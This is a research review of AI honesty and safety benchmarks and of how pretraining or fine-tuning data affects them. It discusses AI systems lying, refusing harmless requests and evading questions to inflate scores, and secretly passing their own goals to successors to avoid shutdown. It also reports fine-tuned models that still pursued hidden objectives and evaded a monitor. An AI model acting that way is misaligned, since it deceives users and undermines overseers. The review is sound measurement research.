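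Item response theory is a way of scoring tests that allows for differences between questions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a version in which the probability that a model passes a question is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability on that benchmark, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. "Ability" means only a tendency to give the response that the benchmark rewards, which may be a refusal. If b = 1 and a = 2, a model with θ = 1 passes half the time and a model with θ = 2 passes 88% of the time. With a = 0.5, the model with θ = 2 would pass only 62% of the time, so we would learn much less from the question.

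This gave each model eight ability estimates. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with a valid score for every question. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They chose three:

| Name given to the factor | Tests that define it | Correlations between the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction | HarmBench with SORRY-Bench, 0.89; each of these with OR-Bench-Hard, between −0.67 and −0.77 |
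| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | 0.52 |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | 0.58 |

The number of factors is less certain than the table suggests. Some statistical criteria favoured two, and a separate analysis of individual questions did not clearly favour two or three. But a single factor fitted badly by every method, so the results give little support for treating these benchmarks as interchangeable measures of "safety".

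Two harmlessness tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, agree very closely when they compare models. But models that score well on them also tend to refuse harmless requests, so a model could improve both scores just by refusing more requests of every kind. MASK has a similar weakness, since a model can improve its honesty score by evading more questions.

Averaging tests makes disagreement between them harder to see. The average correlation between HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard was −0.18, because models that scored higher on the first two tended to score lower on OR-Bench-Hard. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score raised the average correlation to 0.78. A selection of 25 questions could then reproduce the models' ranking on the three-test average with a rank correlation of 0.96, up from 0.79. An average of honesty tests could hide a similar disagreement if one test rewarded models for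 declining to answer and another penalised them for it.

The truthfulness factor had a correlation of 0.01 with refusal strictness, but the factor rests on TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, and Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests. The near-zero correlation therefore doesn't prove that honesty is separate from harmlessness. TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer had a correlation of 0.52, perhaps because both give credit for correcting a false premise, or because their scoring methods happen to favour the same style of reply. Whatever the reason, this can't be agreement between two measures of honesty, because Do-Not-Answer doesn't measure honesty. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that their factor names summarise patterns in the scores and aren't necessarily validated constructs.

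The study therefore doesn't test whether honesty measures agree. None of its tests compares a model's statements with its beliefs, and its evidence on truthfulness comes mainly from a benchmark whose scores correlated with general ability in *Safetywashing*. In the study, models that scored higher on TruthfulQA tended to do worse on AHB, a harm-refusal test that presents harmful requests in unusual styles (correlation −0.56).

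### What models say they value and what they do

One analysis in the MASK paper comes closer to testing whether honesty measures agree, because it compares models' hypothetical choices with their behaviour. Ren and colleagues asked each model to choose between outcomes, and estimated from its choices how much it valued each one. Ten of the outcomes were honest, such as disclosing a hidden flaw in a product one is selling, and ten were dishonest, such as lying to a friend about missing a birthday party. The average value a model placed on the honest outcomes, minus the average for the dishonest ones, measures how much its choices favour honesty.

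Models that placed a higher value on honesty lied less on MASK. The correlation between that value and the lying rate was −0.52 when the analysis included cases without a consistent belief, and stronger when it excluded them. The value is based on a model's preferences between short descriptions, while the lying rate is based on contradictions between its own statements, so this much agreement is hard to attribute to a shared format.

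The two measures agree only partly. A correlation of 0.52 means they share about 27% of their variance, so the form of the test could account for much of the rest. Ren and colleagues excluded models whose choices were too erratic to fit a consistent set of values, so the result applies only to models with fairly consistent preferences. They don't report whether the relationship holds among models of similar size. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's warning about questionnaires therefore still applies. A model's stated values seem to help predict whether it will lie, but not well enough to replace a test of its behaviour.

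GPT-4o's later admissions mostly matched MASK's labels for which of its replies were lies. Because this evidence covers only one model, it can't show whether self-reports would rank a group of models in the same order as MASK does.

### Honesty under pressure and success at deception

Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, compared MASK with a version of the game Among Us that they built in Minecraft. Two "impostors" try to eliminate six "crewmates" without getting caught. The players move around, carry out tasks, and hold meetings where they accuse one another and vote. Twelve models that can process both images and text each played as impostors against every model in the group, including itself, for 1,152 games in total.

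Ahn and colleagues expected models with higher MASK honesty scores to win less often as impostors. The correlation was in that direction but weak (−0.163, p = 0.612). For example, Gemma4-26B-A4B and Kimi-K2.5 had similar honesty scores, 55 and 58, but won 36.5% and 66.7% of their games as impostors.

With only 12 models, the 95% interval for this correlation runs from about −0.67 to 0.45, which includes a strong relationship in the expected direction, no relationship, and a moderate one in the opposite direction. Ahn and colleagues also analysed the games individually and found that the odds of winning were about 8% lower for each 10-point increase in honesty, again with an interval that included no effect. The 1,152 games still involve only 12 honesty scores, so this analysis has less data on honesty than the number of games suggests.

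A larger sample might not settle the matter either, because the game mostly measures skill at deceiving, while MASK measures willingness to lie. Impostors also have to find their way around, choose isolated victims and flee in time. Win rates as an impostor and as a crewmate correlated at 0.71, which suggests that general competence at the game matters a great deal. A model could be honest with users and still play the impostor well, just as an honest person can be good at poker. Even a precisely measured near-zero correlation would therefore be weak evidence about whether MASK measures honesty.

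### Noisy tests or too few models?

Unreliable tests can also weaken correlations, but that is probably not the main problem in these studies. Chance would typically move a win rate based on 96 games by about 5 percentage points, and the 12 models' impostor win rates had a standard deviation of about 11 points, which implies a reliability of roughly 0.8. MASK scores average over many items, so they should be at least as reliable, and the standard correction for unreliability would change the correlation of −0.163 only slightly. The small number of models is a much more serious limitation.

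A model's total score on TruthfulQA can be quite stable even when its marks on individual questions are not. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from the same model more than once, the marks differed on a median of 25% of TruthfulQA's questions, compared with 2.8% for Do-Not-Answer. They attribute this partly to TruthfulQA's automatic scoring, which depends on whether a similarity score falls above or below a threshold. A quarter of TruthfulQA's 817 questions is about 204. If each of those marks is equally likely to change in either direction, most of the changes cancel out, and the totals from two runs typically differ by about 14 questions, or less than two percentage points.

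This reassurance applies only to random errors. If the automatic scoring consistently favours one developer's style of writing, adding questions won't remove that bias. Models can also change between tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one service's marks changed on 33.6% of TruthfulQA questions over two months under the same model name, far more than repeated sampling would explain. A TruthfulQA score and a MASK score from different dates could therefore come from two different models.

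The correlations between TruthfulQA and general ability are strong enough that noise and sample size are unlikely to explain them. Evidence on whether honesty tests agree with each other is much more limited. The best evidence is the moderate correlation between models' stated preferences and their lying on MASK, and none of these studies reports how TruthfulQA, MASK and BeHonest correlate across the same models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' set of 134 models would be large enough to give a useful answer. If the models were independent, a correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% interval of about 0.14 to 0.45, but many of them are closely related, so the real interval would be wider. Even a high correlation would show only that the tests rank models similarly, not that the same training documents affect scores on each test.

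## Do different tests give credit to the same training documents?

Suppose developers who filter their web text most carefully also tend to include more transcripts of honest customer service. Their models would do well on a knowledge test because of the filtered text and on an honesty test because of the transcripts. The two tests would rank released models similarly, even though different documents raised the scores on each.

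Two honesty tests can also disagree about released models while crediting the same pretraining documents. For example, the transcripts might raise scores on both tests equally, while post-training raises one score and lowers the other. To find out whether two tests credit the same documents, researchers have to estimate each document's influence on both tests and check whether the two sets of estimates correlate.

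### When two metrics credit the same documents

If two target metrics have gradients a and b, and the model's loss on a document has gradient g, then by the influence formula the document's influence is −aᵀH⁻¹g on the first metric and −bᵀH⁻¹g on the second. Under two assumptions, the correlation between these scores over all the documents has a simple expression.

- The document gradients average zero, as they do when training has reached a minimum of the average loss.
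- The covariance of the document gradients, which is then the average of ggᵀ, equals H. This is true at the minimum if the model's probabilities match the process that produced the text.

Both sets of scores then average zero, and their covariance is

average of (aᵀH⁻¹g)(gᵀH⁻¹b) = aᵀH⁻¹HH⁻¹b = aᵀH⁻¹b

By the same reasoning, the variances are aᵀH⁻¹a and bᵀH⁻¹b. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

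correlation = aᵀH⁻¹b / √(aᵀH⁻¹a × bᵀH⁻¹b)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two metric gradients, weighted by H⁻¹. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles under that weighting. The weighting gives more influence to directions in which changing the model's parameters has little effect on the training loss.

Real models meet these conditions only roughly, because training usually stops before reaching a minimum and no language model exactly matches the process that produced its training text. If the document gradients have a different covariance matrix C, the weighting becomes H⁻¹CH⁻¹. Researchers should therefore calculate the correlation directly from the influence scores, but the formula still shows what the correlation depends on.

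A model with two parameters shows how much disagreement a fairly high correlation can hide. Let H be the identity matrix, so that the weighting makes no difference, and let a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8). Both gradients have length 1, so the correlation is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. For a document with g = (−1, 2), the scores are

influence on the first metric = −(1 × (−1) + 0 × 2) = +1

influence on the second metric = −(0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 2) = −1

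A researcher using the first test would want to keep this document, but one using the second would want to remove it. Such documents needn't be rare. If the two sets of scores were jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6, about 30% of documents would have opposite signs on the two tests. Fewer than a fifth of the documents in the top 1% for one test would also be in the top 1% for the other.

The same gradients show why correlations across models are a poor substitute for correlations over documents. Suppose a group of models differ so little that each test score changes linearly with the parameters. If the models differ almost entirely in the first parameter, both tests will rank them in nearly the same order. If the two parameters vary equally but have a correlation of −0.75 with each other, the test scores will be uncorrelated. The correlation over documents is 0.6 in both cases.

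### Social reasoning and the documents behind it

No published study appears to trace a model's results on several honesty tests to its pretraining data. The closest comparison concerns social reasoning, the ability to interpret people's feelings, beliefs and intentions. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) traced results on four multiple-choice benchmarks to the pretraining data of OLMo3-7B, a model whose training text is public.

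| | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Social | SocialIQA (everyday social situations) | MMLU Social Sciences |
| STEM | ARC-Challenge (science problems) | MMLU STEM |

Influence scores for single documents are noisy, so Matlin and colleagues averaged them over groups. Classifiers assigned each document one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, making 576 groups, such as discussions of social life in question-and-answer forums. The researchers sampled up to 10,000 documents from each group, about 5.7 million in total. They estimated each document's influence with TrackStar, which compares compressed versions of the document's gradient and the test's gradient. For each benchmark, they rescaled the 576 group averages to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

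The largest group in the corpus has over 100,000 times as many documents as the smallest, but most groups are equally represented in the sample. A group's score therefore describes the effect of a typical document in it, not the whole group's contribution to the model.

The table combines the main results with figures from the study's project page, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026). The third column covers customer-support text about literature, the group that scored highest on SocialIQA. The last column comes from an unlearning experiment described below.

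| Benchmark | Correlation with SocialIQA over the 576 groups | Score for literature customer support | Extra accuracy lost after targeted unlearning, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | – | +16.00 | 1.60 (1.3 to 2.2) |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.06 | −7.31 | 0.17 (−0.18 to 0.42) |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.22 | −1.92 | −0.26 (−0.43 to −0.09) |
| MMLU STEM | 0.09 | −5.75 | 0.20 (−0.03 to 0.55) |

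The two social benchmarks credited almost unrelated sets of documents. Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, points out in *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) that social-science knowledge had much more in common with the STEM tests. Someone choosing training text to improve "social ability" would choose very different documents depending on the benchmark they used.

How closely the other three benchmarks agreed is less clear. Matlin and colleagues report correlations among them of 0.76 to 0.86 in the text, but 0.53 to 0.86 in two captions. The captions are probably right, because the paper also reports that these correlations are on average 0.52 higher than SocialIQA's with the same benchmarks. That implies an average of about 0.64, which is too low for the range in the text.

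SocialIQA's low correlations also depend heavily on one group, literature customer support. This group consists of about 34,000 short documents, including book-club questions and answers, in a corpus of more than a billion. Because of the rescaling, the squares of SocialIQA's 576 scores add up to 576, and this group's score of 16 accounts for 256 of that. Without the group, SocialIQA's correlations with the other benchmarks would be about 0.35 to 0.37. SocialIQA would still differ most from the others, but by much less.

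Tests can also agree for reasons unrelated to what they are meant to measure. Matlin and colleagues scored further tests of social and moral judgement, including BBQ, a test of social bias. Technical documentation about politics had a positive score on all twelve tests in one comparison, averaging 3.47, but it averaged 3.57 on the STEM control tests. The twelve tests' agreement about this group therefore isn't evidence of anything specific to social reasoning. If several honesty tests credited technical manuals, researchers would also need to check whether accuracy tests credited them just as much.

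### Checking the scores by unlearning

Matlin and colleagues tested whether the influential documents mattered by using unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget chosen text while keeping its other abilities. For each of 24 topics, they trained the base model to forget either the documents with the highest influence on a benchmark or random documents from the same topic. They compared the losses in accuracy, using three runs for each topic.

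SocialIQA was the only benchmark on which targeted unlearning clearly did more damage than random unlearning. The differences on the two MMLU tests were small and uncertain, and on ARC-Challenge random unlearning did slightly more damage. The experiment therefore supports SocialIQA's scores better than those for the other three benchmarks, and some of the apparent disagreement between benchmarks could come from poor estimates for those three.

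A follow-up used ToMBench, a test of reasoning about other people's minds. Unlearning text about social life reduced accuracy on questions about hints, social blunders and puzzling remarks by 24 percentage points more than a control did (95% interval 11 to 38). Unlearning science text had almost no effect. Across topics, the influence scores had roughly zero rank correlation with the damage from unlearning. They had ranked social life only in the middle, although unlearning it did the most damage.

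Part of the reason may be that the two procedures used different models. The document gradients came from the base model and the test gradients from its post-trained version, but the unlearning used only the base model. Unlearning also differs from training without the documents, so neither result can be taken as the true effect of the data.

### Where stated confidence comes from

The attribution study closest to honesty is about the confidence that models express in their answers. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) used a four-step method called TracVC to ask whether this confidence is influenced more by training text about the question or by text that merely resembles an expression of confidence.

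1. The model answers a question and then gives a probability that its answer is correct.
2. A search engine finds the ten training documents that best match the words of the question and answer, and the ten that best match the request for a probability and the model's reply.
3. Each document gets an influence score, which is the cosine similarity between its gradient and the gradient of the whole exchange.
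4. Each question-related document is compared with each confidence-related one, making 100 comparisons per question. The final ratio is the number of comparisons that question-related documents win divided by the number they lose.

A ratio above 1 means that question-related text has more influence. These are the results for pretraining data, using the post-trained version of each model:

| Model | TruthfulQA | All five question sets | All five, leaving out the stated confidence |
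|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.43 | 1.12 | 1.15 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.30 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

For OLMo2-13B, question-related documents won only about 43% of the comparisons. Xia and colleagues suggest that this model may have learned to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. For the two smaller models, question-related documents tended to win, particularly on TruthfulQA.

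The last column makes this interpretation doubtful. Xia and colleagues recalculated the influence scores after removing the model's stated confidence from the target, and the ratios hardly changed. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it may also mean that the ratios mostly reflect how documents affect the question, the answer and the wording of the request.

Which type of document appears more influential also depends on how the scores are summarised. For OLMo2-13B, the single most influential document was usually confidence-related, but the ten question-related documents had the higher average score. TracVC is also limited to documents that share words with the exchange, so it could miss text that made the model more cautious in general.

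Even a perfect version of TracVC would not measure a document's contribution to calibration, because a document that makes the model more likely to say "0.9" gets the same credit whether the answer is right or wrong. A model that says "0.9" about the kettle being dishwasher-safe might be overconfident, or might also be lying about its confidence. TracVC also targets only one metric, so it can't show whether another honesty test would credit the same documents.

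### Disagreement between estimators

Two document rankings can differ because the tests reward different things or because researchers estimated influence in different ways. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) studied the second possibility in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. They compared 12 methods in four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven base models on five datasets each and scored 1,000 documents for every combination.

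Rankings from different families of methods correlated weakly in all the models. Those from gradient methods and embedding methods were almost uncorrelated. Rankings within a family generally agreed moderately. So if one group studied MASK with gradients and another studied TruthfulQA with embeddings, their rankings could look unrelated even if the two tests rewarded exactly the same behaviour.

Schoenegger and Roth also measured how well one method's scores predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within families, compared with 50% for guessing. They found that some methods' scores predicted each other's pairwise rankings well even though their full rankings barely correlated, and they suggest that agreement on the relative importance of documents may be enough for many uses.

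This is less reassuring than it sounds. Pairwise comparisons fully determine a ranking, so two methods that order 75% of pairs the same way have a Kendall rank correlation of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, which isn't negligible. The explanation is probably that the prediction test fits a separate weight for each test example. The weight can be negative, so a method that gets 75% of pairs backwards scores as well as one that gets 75% right. Someone choosing training data with such a method could keep the documents they meant to remove.

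Using one estimator for every test, as Matlin and colleagues did, avoids this problem but introduces another. If the estimator overrates long documents, for example, it may do so for every test, which would make the tests seem to agree more than they do. This is method variance again, with the estimator as the shared method.

The best estimator also depends on the task, since no method was best at everything in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025). One task was to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among about 10,000 harmless ones. The methods did substantially worse when the harmless examples included safe refusals of toxic requests, which look much like the unsafe examples. Honesty is likely to be at least as difficult, because a transcript in which a shop assistant lies about a kettle may differ by only a word or two from one in which the assistant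 tells the truth.

### Bad advice and emergent misalignment

The most encouraging evidence comes from research on harmful behaviour. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned models on 5,900 examples of wrong advice about cars, careers or education. They asked the models 44 other questions and used a second language model to score the replies for misalignment.

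The researchers calculated influence by contrasting the gradients of better and worse replies to the same question, much as Coalson and colleagues did with toxic and safe text. To check the influence scores, the researchers removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, with 12 runs per condition. OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned replies about 45% of the time after training on all the career advice.

| Examples removed | Misaligned replies |
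|---|---|
| Random fifth | About 45% |
| Most influential fifth | About 40% |
| Least influential fifth | Almost 55% |

The scores were informative in the middle of the ranking as well as at the extremes. The EK-FAC and plain gradient similarity estimators gave similar results.

Paulo and colleagues also divided the 44 questions into three categories: the model's persona and worldview, everyday personal advice, and safety. They ranked the training examples using one category at a time, then tested the retrained models on the others. Rankings from one category predicted misalignment in the other two almost as well as rankings from the matching category did. Questions as different as what the model would do as ruler of the world and how to put out a pan fire therefore gave credit to much the same examples.

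This supports the view that one test can be enough, and the evidence comes from retraining as well as influence scores. But the three categories shared a format and a judge, and each model was trained on only one kind of bad advice. That training may push the model mainly in one direction, which would make the categories' metric gradients nearly parallel. Pretraining text is much more varied, and tests such as MASK and TruthfulQA differ from each other more than these categories do.

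Rankings of which examples mattered differed more between models than between training runs of the same model. Rankings from different runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. For car advice, most pairs of different models had rank correlations between 0.3 and 0.6, and for careers and education some correlations were negative. Scores from another model still helped to select examples for OLMo, but OLMo's own scores generally worked better.

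Measuring how well a test's rankings of the training documents agree across training runs helps researchers interpret its agreement with another test. Suppose two honesty tests produce rankings that correlate at 0.6 on the same model, and each test's rankings correlate at 0.8 across separate training runs. The usual correction for unreliability would raise the correlation between the tests to 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. If researchers ran one test on a Llama model and the other on a Qwen model, a correlation of 0.6 would be much harder to interpret, because even the same test could produce quite different rankings on the two models.

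## When training data is changed, does the effect reach other honesty tests?

An influence score predicts what would happen if the training data changed. Researchers can check the prediction with a data intervention, in which they change the data, train again and measure the result. If some documents make a model more honest, adding them should also improve its results on honesty tests that played no part in choosing or writing those documents. Pretraining a new model for each change is expensive, so there is little direct evidence. The most relevant experiment measured misaligned behaviour in general, including dishonesty.

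### Pretraining on documents about AI

Web text contains many stories and essays about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether a model that reads such text and is then told it is an AI becomes more likely to act the same way. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained them on another 50 billion. There were four versions of the data:

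- The unfiltered version was ordinary web text.
- For the filtered version, a keyword list removed most text about AI (about 9% of the pretraining documents), and repeats of other documents filled the gap.
- The third version was unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about misaligned AI, which made up about 1% of the total.
- The fourth was unfiltered text plus the same proportion of synthetic documents about well-behaved AI.

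The test has 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly pass on its own. The misaligned action always has some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions, basing 2,671 on articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety and 1,503 on a textbook.

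For each article question, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind. These included news stories, lecture transcripts and science fiction in which an AI faces a similar choice and explains its decision. The textbook questions had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect carries over to new situations.

The table gives the share of misaligned choices. All four models received the same post-training, and the post-training results are for prompts that didn't tell the model what kind of assistant to be.

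| Pretraining data | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

Documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, which extended to the textbook questions and mostly persisted after post-training. Documents about misaligned AI had a much smaller effect on the base model and none on the textbook questions.

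Every question appears with its options in both orders, so a model that guessed or always picked the first option would score 50%. The unfiltered base model scored close to that, at 45%, and also had the strongest tendency to favour one position, so it may have had little preference between the two actions. Training on the well-behaved documents gave the model a clear preference, while training on the misaligned ones left its score near 50%.

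Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition, at roughly $35,000 each. Their error bars show how much the score varies across eight prompt layouts, not how much it would vary between training runs. Variation between runs hardly matters for the fall from 45% to 9%, especially since five other models given documents about well-behaved AI, at various stages of training and with or without filtering, all scored 6% or lower. But it could easily account for the rise from 45% to 51%.

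### A reversal after post-training

The most surprising result in the table is that, after post-training, the model trained on text about misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices (27%) than the unfiltered model (35%). It also made fewer on the textbook questions and with each of three system prompts describing an AI assistant. But all these comparisons use the same two trained models, so the difference could come from an unusual training run.

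The reversal also depends on when the model read the documents. Tice and colleagues trained further models that saw the synthetic text only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens at the very end. These are the results on the article questions, before and after post-training:

| When the model read the documents | Misaligned AI | Well-behaved AI |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 50.8% → 26.9% | 9.2% → 13.2% |
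| In midtraining only | 67.2% → 44.6% | 6.0% → 24.2% |
| At the very end | 73.5% → 45.7% | 0.9% → 15.2% |

Documents about misaligned AI had a much larger effect on the base model when they were added late in training, although there were only about a tenth as many. These late documents also raised misaligned choices on the textbook questions, to 60% and 68%. The earlier finding that such documents don't affect new situations therefore holds only when they are spread throughout training. Adding them late also left the post-trained model worse than the unfiltered one.

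The same kind of document can be harmful or helpful depending on when the model is trained on it and whether researchers test the model before or after post-training. Even documents about well-behaved AI helped the base model most when added at the very end, but helped the post-trained model most when included throughout. Tice and colleagues don't have a good explanation for all of these results. For example, in the model trained on documents about misaligned AI throughout, misaligned choices fell sharply early in midtraining, even though the proportion of such documents stayed the same.

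### How much of this is honesty?

The questions cover deception, sycophancy, power seeking, self-preservation and resistance to oversight. Tice and colleagues chart the 20 most common topics, but give misalignment rates only for each set of questions as a whole, so the rate for honesty could be very different from the overall rate. Suppose a quarter of the article questions concern honesty. The model trained on well-behaved documents made the misaligned choice on 9.2% of all article questions. If every one of those choices fell in the honesty quarter, its rate there would be 9.2 / 0.25 = 36.8%, not far below the unfiltered model's overall 44.7%. This extreme case is probably not what happened, but the pooled score doesn't exclude it. The models and questions are public, so someone could work out the real figure without any new training.

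In some questions, honesty also conflicts with other things people want from a model. In one, the model has instructions that it must not reveal, and a suspicious user asks whether anything undisclosed is influencing its replies. The answer key counts telling the user as aligned and keeping the secret as misaligned, but a test of obedience to the operator would score these answers the opposite way. GPT-5.2 chose to keep the secret, and Tice and colleagues list the question among a few borderline ones.

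Every question has the same format, and none tests whether the model says what it believes. A model can choose "express genuine uncertainty" from a list and still sound certain when a customer asks about a kettle. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe this gap between questionnaires and conduct.

The added documents are also very close to the test. Each one retells the situation in an article question and explains what the AI did, so training on them is not far from training on the answers to those questions. The textbook questions are a better check, but the same model wrote them in the same style. In both sets, the aligned option often has the AI report something to its human overseers and accept some disadvantage as a result. A model that learned to pick such options would do well on both sets without learning much about honesty.

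An experiment with fiction makes this worry more serious. Tice and colleagues tried midtraining on stories with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The stories worked much less well than the targeted documents. They use many tokens on plot and scenery, which may partly explain this, but Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the main reason may be that the targeted documents resemble the test.

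### Checks against other tests

Two checks support the test as a measure of misalignment in a broad sense. GPT-5.2 made the misaligned choice less than 1% of the time when prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A capable model can therefore tell which choice the test counts as misaligned, but the same result shows that such a model can produce almost any score it is asked for.

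For the second check, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, which is known to cause emergent misalignment. Misaligned choices rose substantially. This is decent evidence for the test, just as higher scores among patients with anxiety would be for an anxiety test. But these models get worse in many ways at once, so the check can't show that the score measures honesty in particular. On a separate set of open-ended questions, the well-behaved documents did not consistently protect models against the effects of this fine-tuning.

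The experiment also included TRAIT, a personality questionnaire with 8,000 multiple-choice questions. It covers the "Big Five" traits, such as agreeableness, and three darker ones (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy). Machiavellianism, a disposition to manipulate people, is probably the closest to dishonesty. Tice and colleagues report that the documents about well-behaved AI lowered base models' scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy, although they name a different model as the lowest scorer in their chart's caption. The Big Five scores barely changed, and post-training removed most of the differences in the darker traits.

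Filtering text about AI out of the training data reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 31% on one test but raised scores for darker personality traits on the other. Tice and colleagues suspect that the filtered model had learned little about how an AI should behave, so its personality answers moved closer to chance. Whether the filter appears to have made the model better or worse behaved therefore depends on which test is used.

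Greater knowledge is unlikely to explain the main result. After post-training, the model whose training included text about well-behaved AI throughout averaged 45% on seven capability tests, compared with 49% for the unfiltered model.

### Toxic text and the later assistant

Work on harmlessness gives a clearer example of a conclusion that changes after post-training. Li and colleagues, who found that training on 4chan posts made base models more toxic but easier to steer away from toxicity, also tried more common kinds of post-training. This table compares models trained on clean text with models whose data was 10% 4chan posts. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower scores mean less toxicity.

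| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text | 10% 4chan | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | +8.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning (training on example replies) | 39.3 | 37.6 | −1.7 |
| DPO (training on preference pairs) | 38.9 | 27.5 | −11.4 |
| Strong steering of activations | 19.8 | 2.6 | −17.2 |

The 4chan posts made little difference to the model's toxicity after supervised fine-tuning but left it much less toxic after DPO. The DPO result matters most here because it extends the finding from steering to a common post-training method. Li and colleagues trained only two models for each mixture.

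Strong steering also damages the model's ordinary language, and it damaged the 4chan model more, so the last row makes that model look better than it is. It is fairer to compare the 4chan model under weak steering with the clean model under strong steering. In that comparison, the 4chan model was still less toxic, at 16.3 compared with 19.8, and it predicted ordinary text better.

Li and colleagues use a toy model to explain why adding toxic text to the training data makes toxicity easier to suppress. The model has to represent more features than its internal space has dimensions, so features share directions and changing one disturbs others. When a rare feature became more common in the training data, its direction overlapped less with the rest. If toxicity behaves the same way in a language model, later training can reduce it while disturbing other features less.

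The advantage was less certain on a different test of harmlessness. Li and colleagues used an automated attack to find prompts that would make the strongly steered models produce harmful content. The attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. With 200 requests, chance alone could produce a gap of that size.

Lies in the training data may not work like toxic posts, because lies are harder to recognise in a text than insults are. A similar effect is still plausible, since a model may need examples of deceit to represent it distinctly.

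### Training models to admit errors

Changing post-training data is cheaper than changing pretraining data, and researchers have tested its effects on honesty more directly. These studies can show whether an effect on one kind of honesty carries over to another, but they are only indirect evidence about pretraining, because the model already has its knowledge and most of its abilities when post-training begins.

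The best case for broad transfer comes from *Spilling the Beans* by Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations based on 385 school-level questions. The assistant gives a correct answer in half of the conversations and a false one in the other half. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant always replies honestly.

They tested the model on four long tasks with a very different kind of secret. In one, the model acts as a tutor while trying to get the user's email address, under instructions to keep this aim confidential. Afterwards, an interrogator asks whether it had a hidden objective. The score is

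F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the model's admissions that are correct and R is the share of hidden objectives it admits to. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having one and scored 0. The fine-tuned model scored 0.98. Further questioning recovered between 28% and 100% of the details of the objective, depending on the task, compared with none before.

The transfer from trivia questions to secret instructions is impressive, but the training didn't reduce the deception itself. The fine-tuned model pursued its hidden objectives about as successfully as before and evaded a monitor about as often. In the kettle shop, such a model might still tell the customer that the kettle is dishwasher-safe, then admit when asked that this was false. A test of later admissions would show a large improvement, while a test of the original statement would show none.

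Some of the improvement might also have come from the model becoming less obedient to system prompts. The instruction to keep the objective secret was in the system prompt, and fine-tuning reduced how often the model followed system prompts that conflicted with the user's wishes, from 72% to 61%. Li, Phuong and Tan think this contributed but was unlikely to be the main cause.

They also varied the data to find out what makes the effect transfer. When they trained the model only on the admissions, without training it to give the false answers first, most of the transfer disappeared. Another experiment used very hard questions that the model always got wrong, usually with the same answer. Training the model to say that its usual answer was false, which was correct, produced little transfer. Training it to say that the answer was true, as it apparently believed, restored much of the transfer.

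This suggests that a document's effect on honesty can depend on the model's beliefs. Training on the same conversation could lead one model to report its beliefs and another, with different beliefs, to contradict them. An attribution method's ranking of documents by their effect on honesty might therefore carry over poorly to a model with different beliefs.

### When the admitted errors are the model's own

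A drawback of the method is that it trains the model to give false answers. In a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to avoid this by using mistakes that GPT-4.1 already made. They compared these mistakes with wrong answers that the model never gave, keeping the questions and the wording of the conversations the same.

| Measure | Wrong answers supplied | Model's own errors |
|---|---|---|
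| Admitting errors under instructions to conceal them | 48 points | 5 points |
| Wrong answers to factual questions the original model got right | 48% | 11% |

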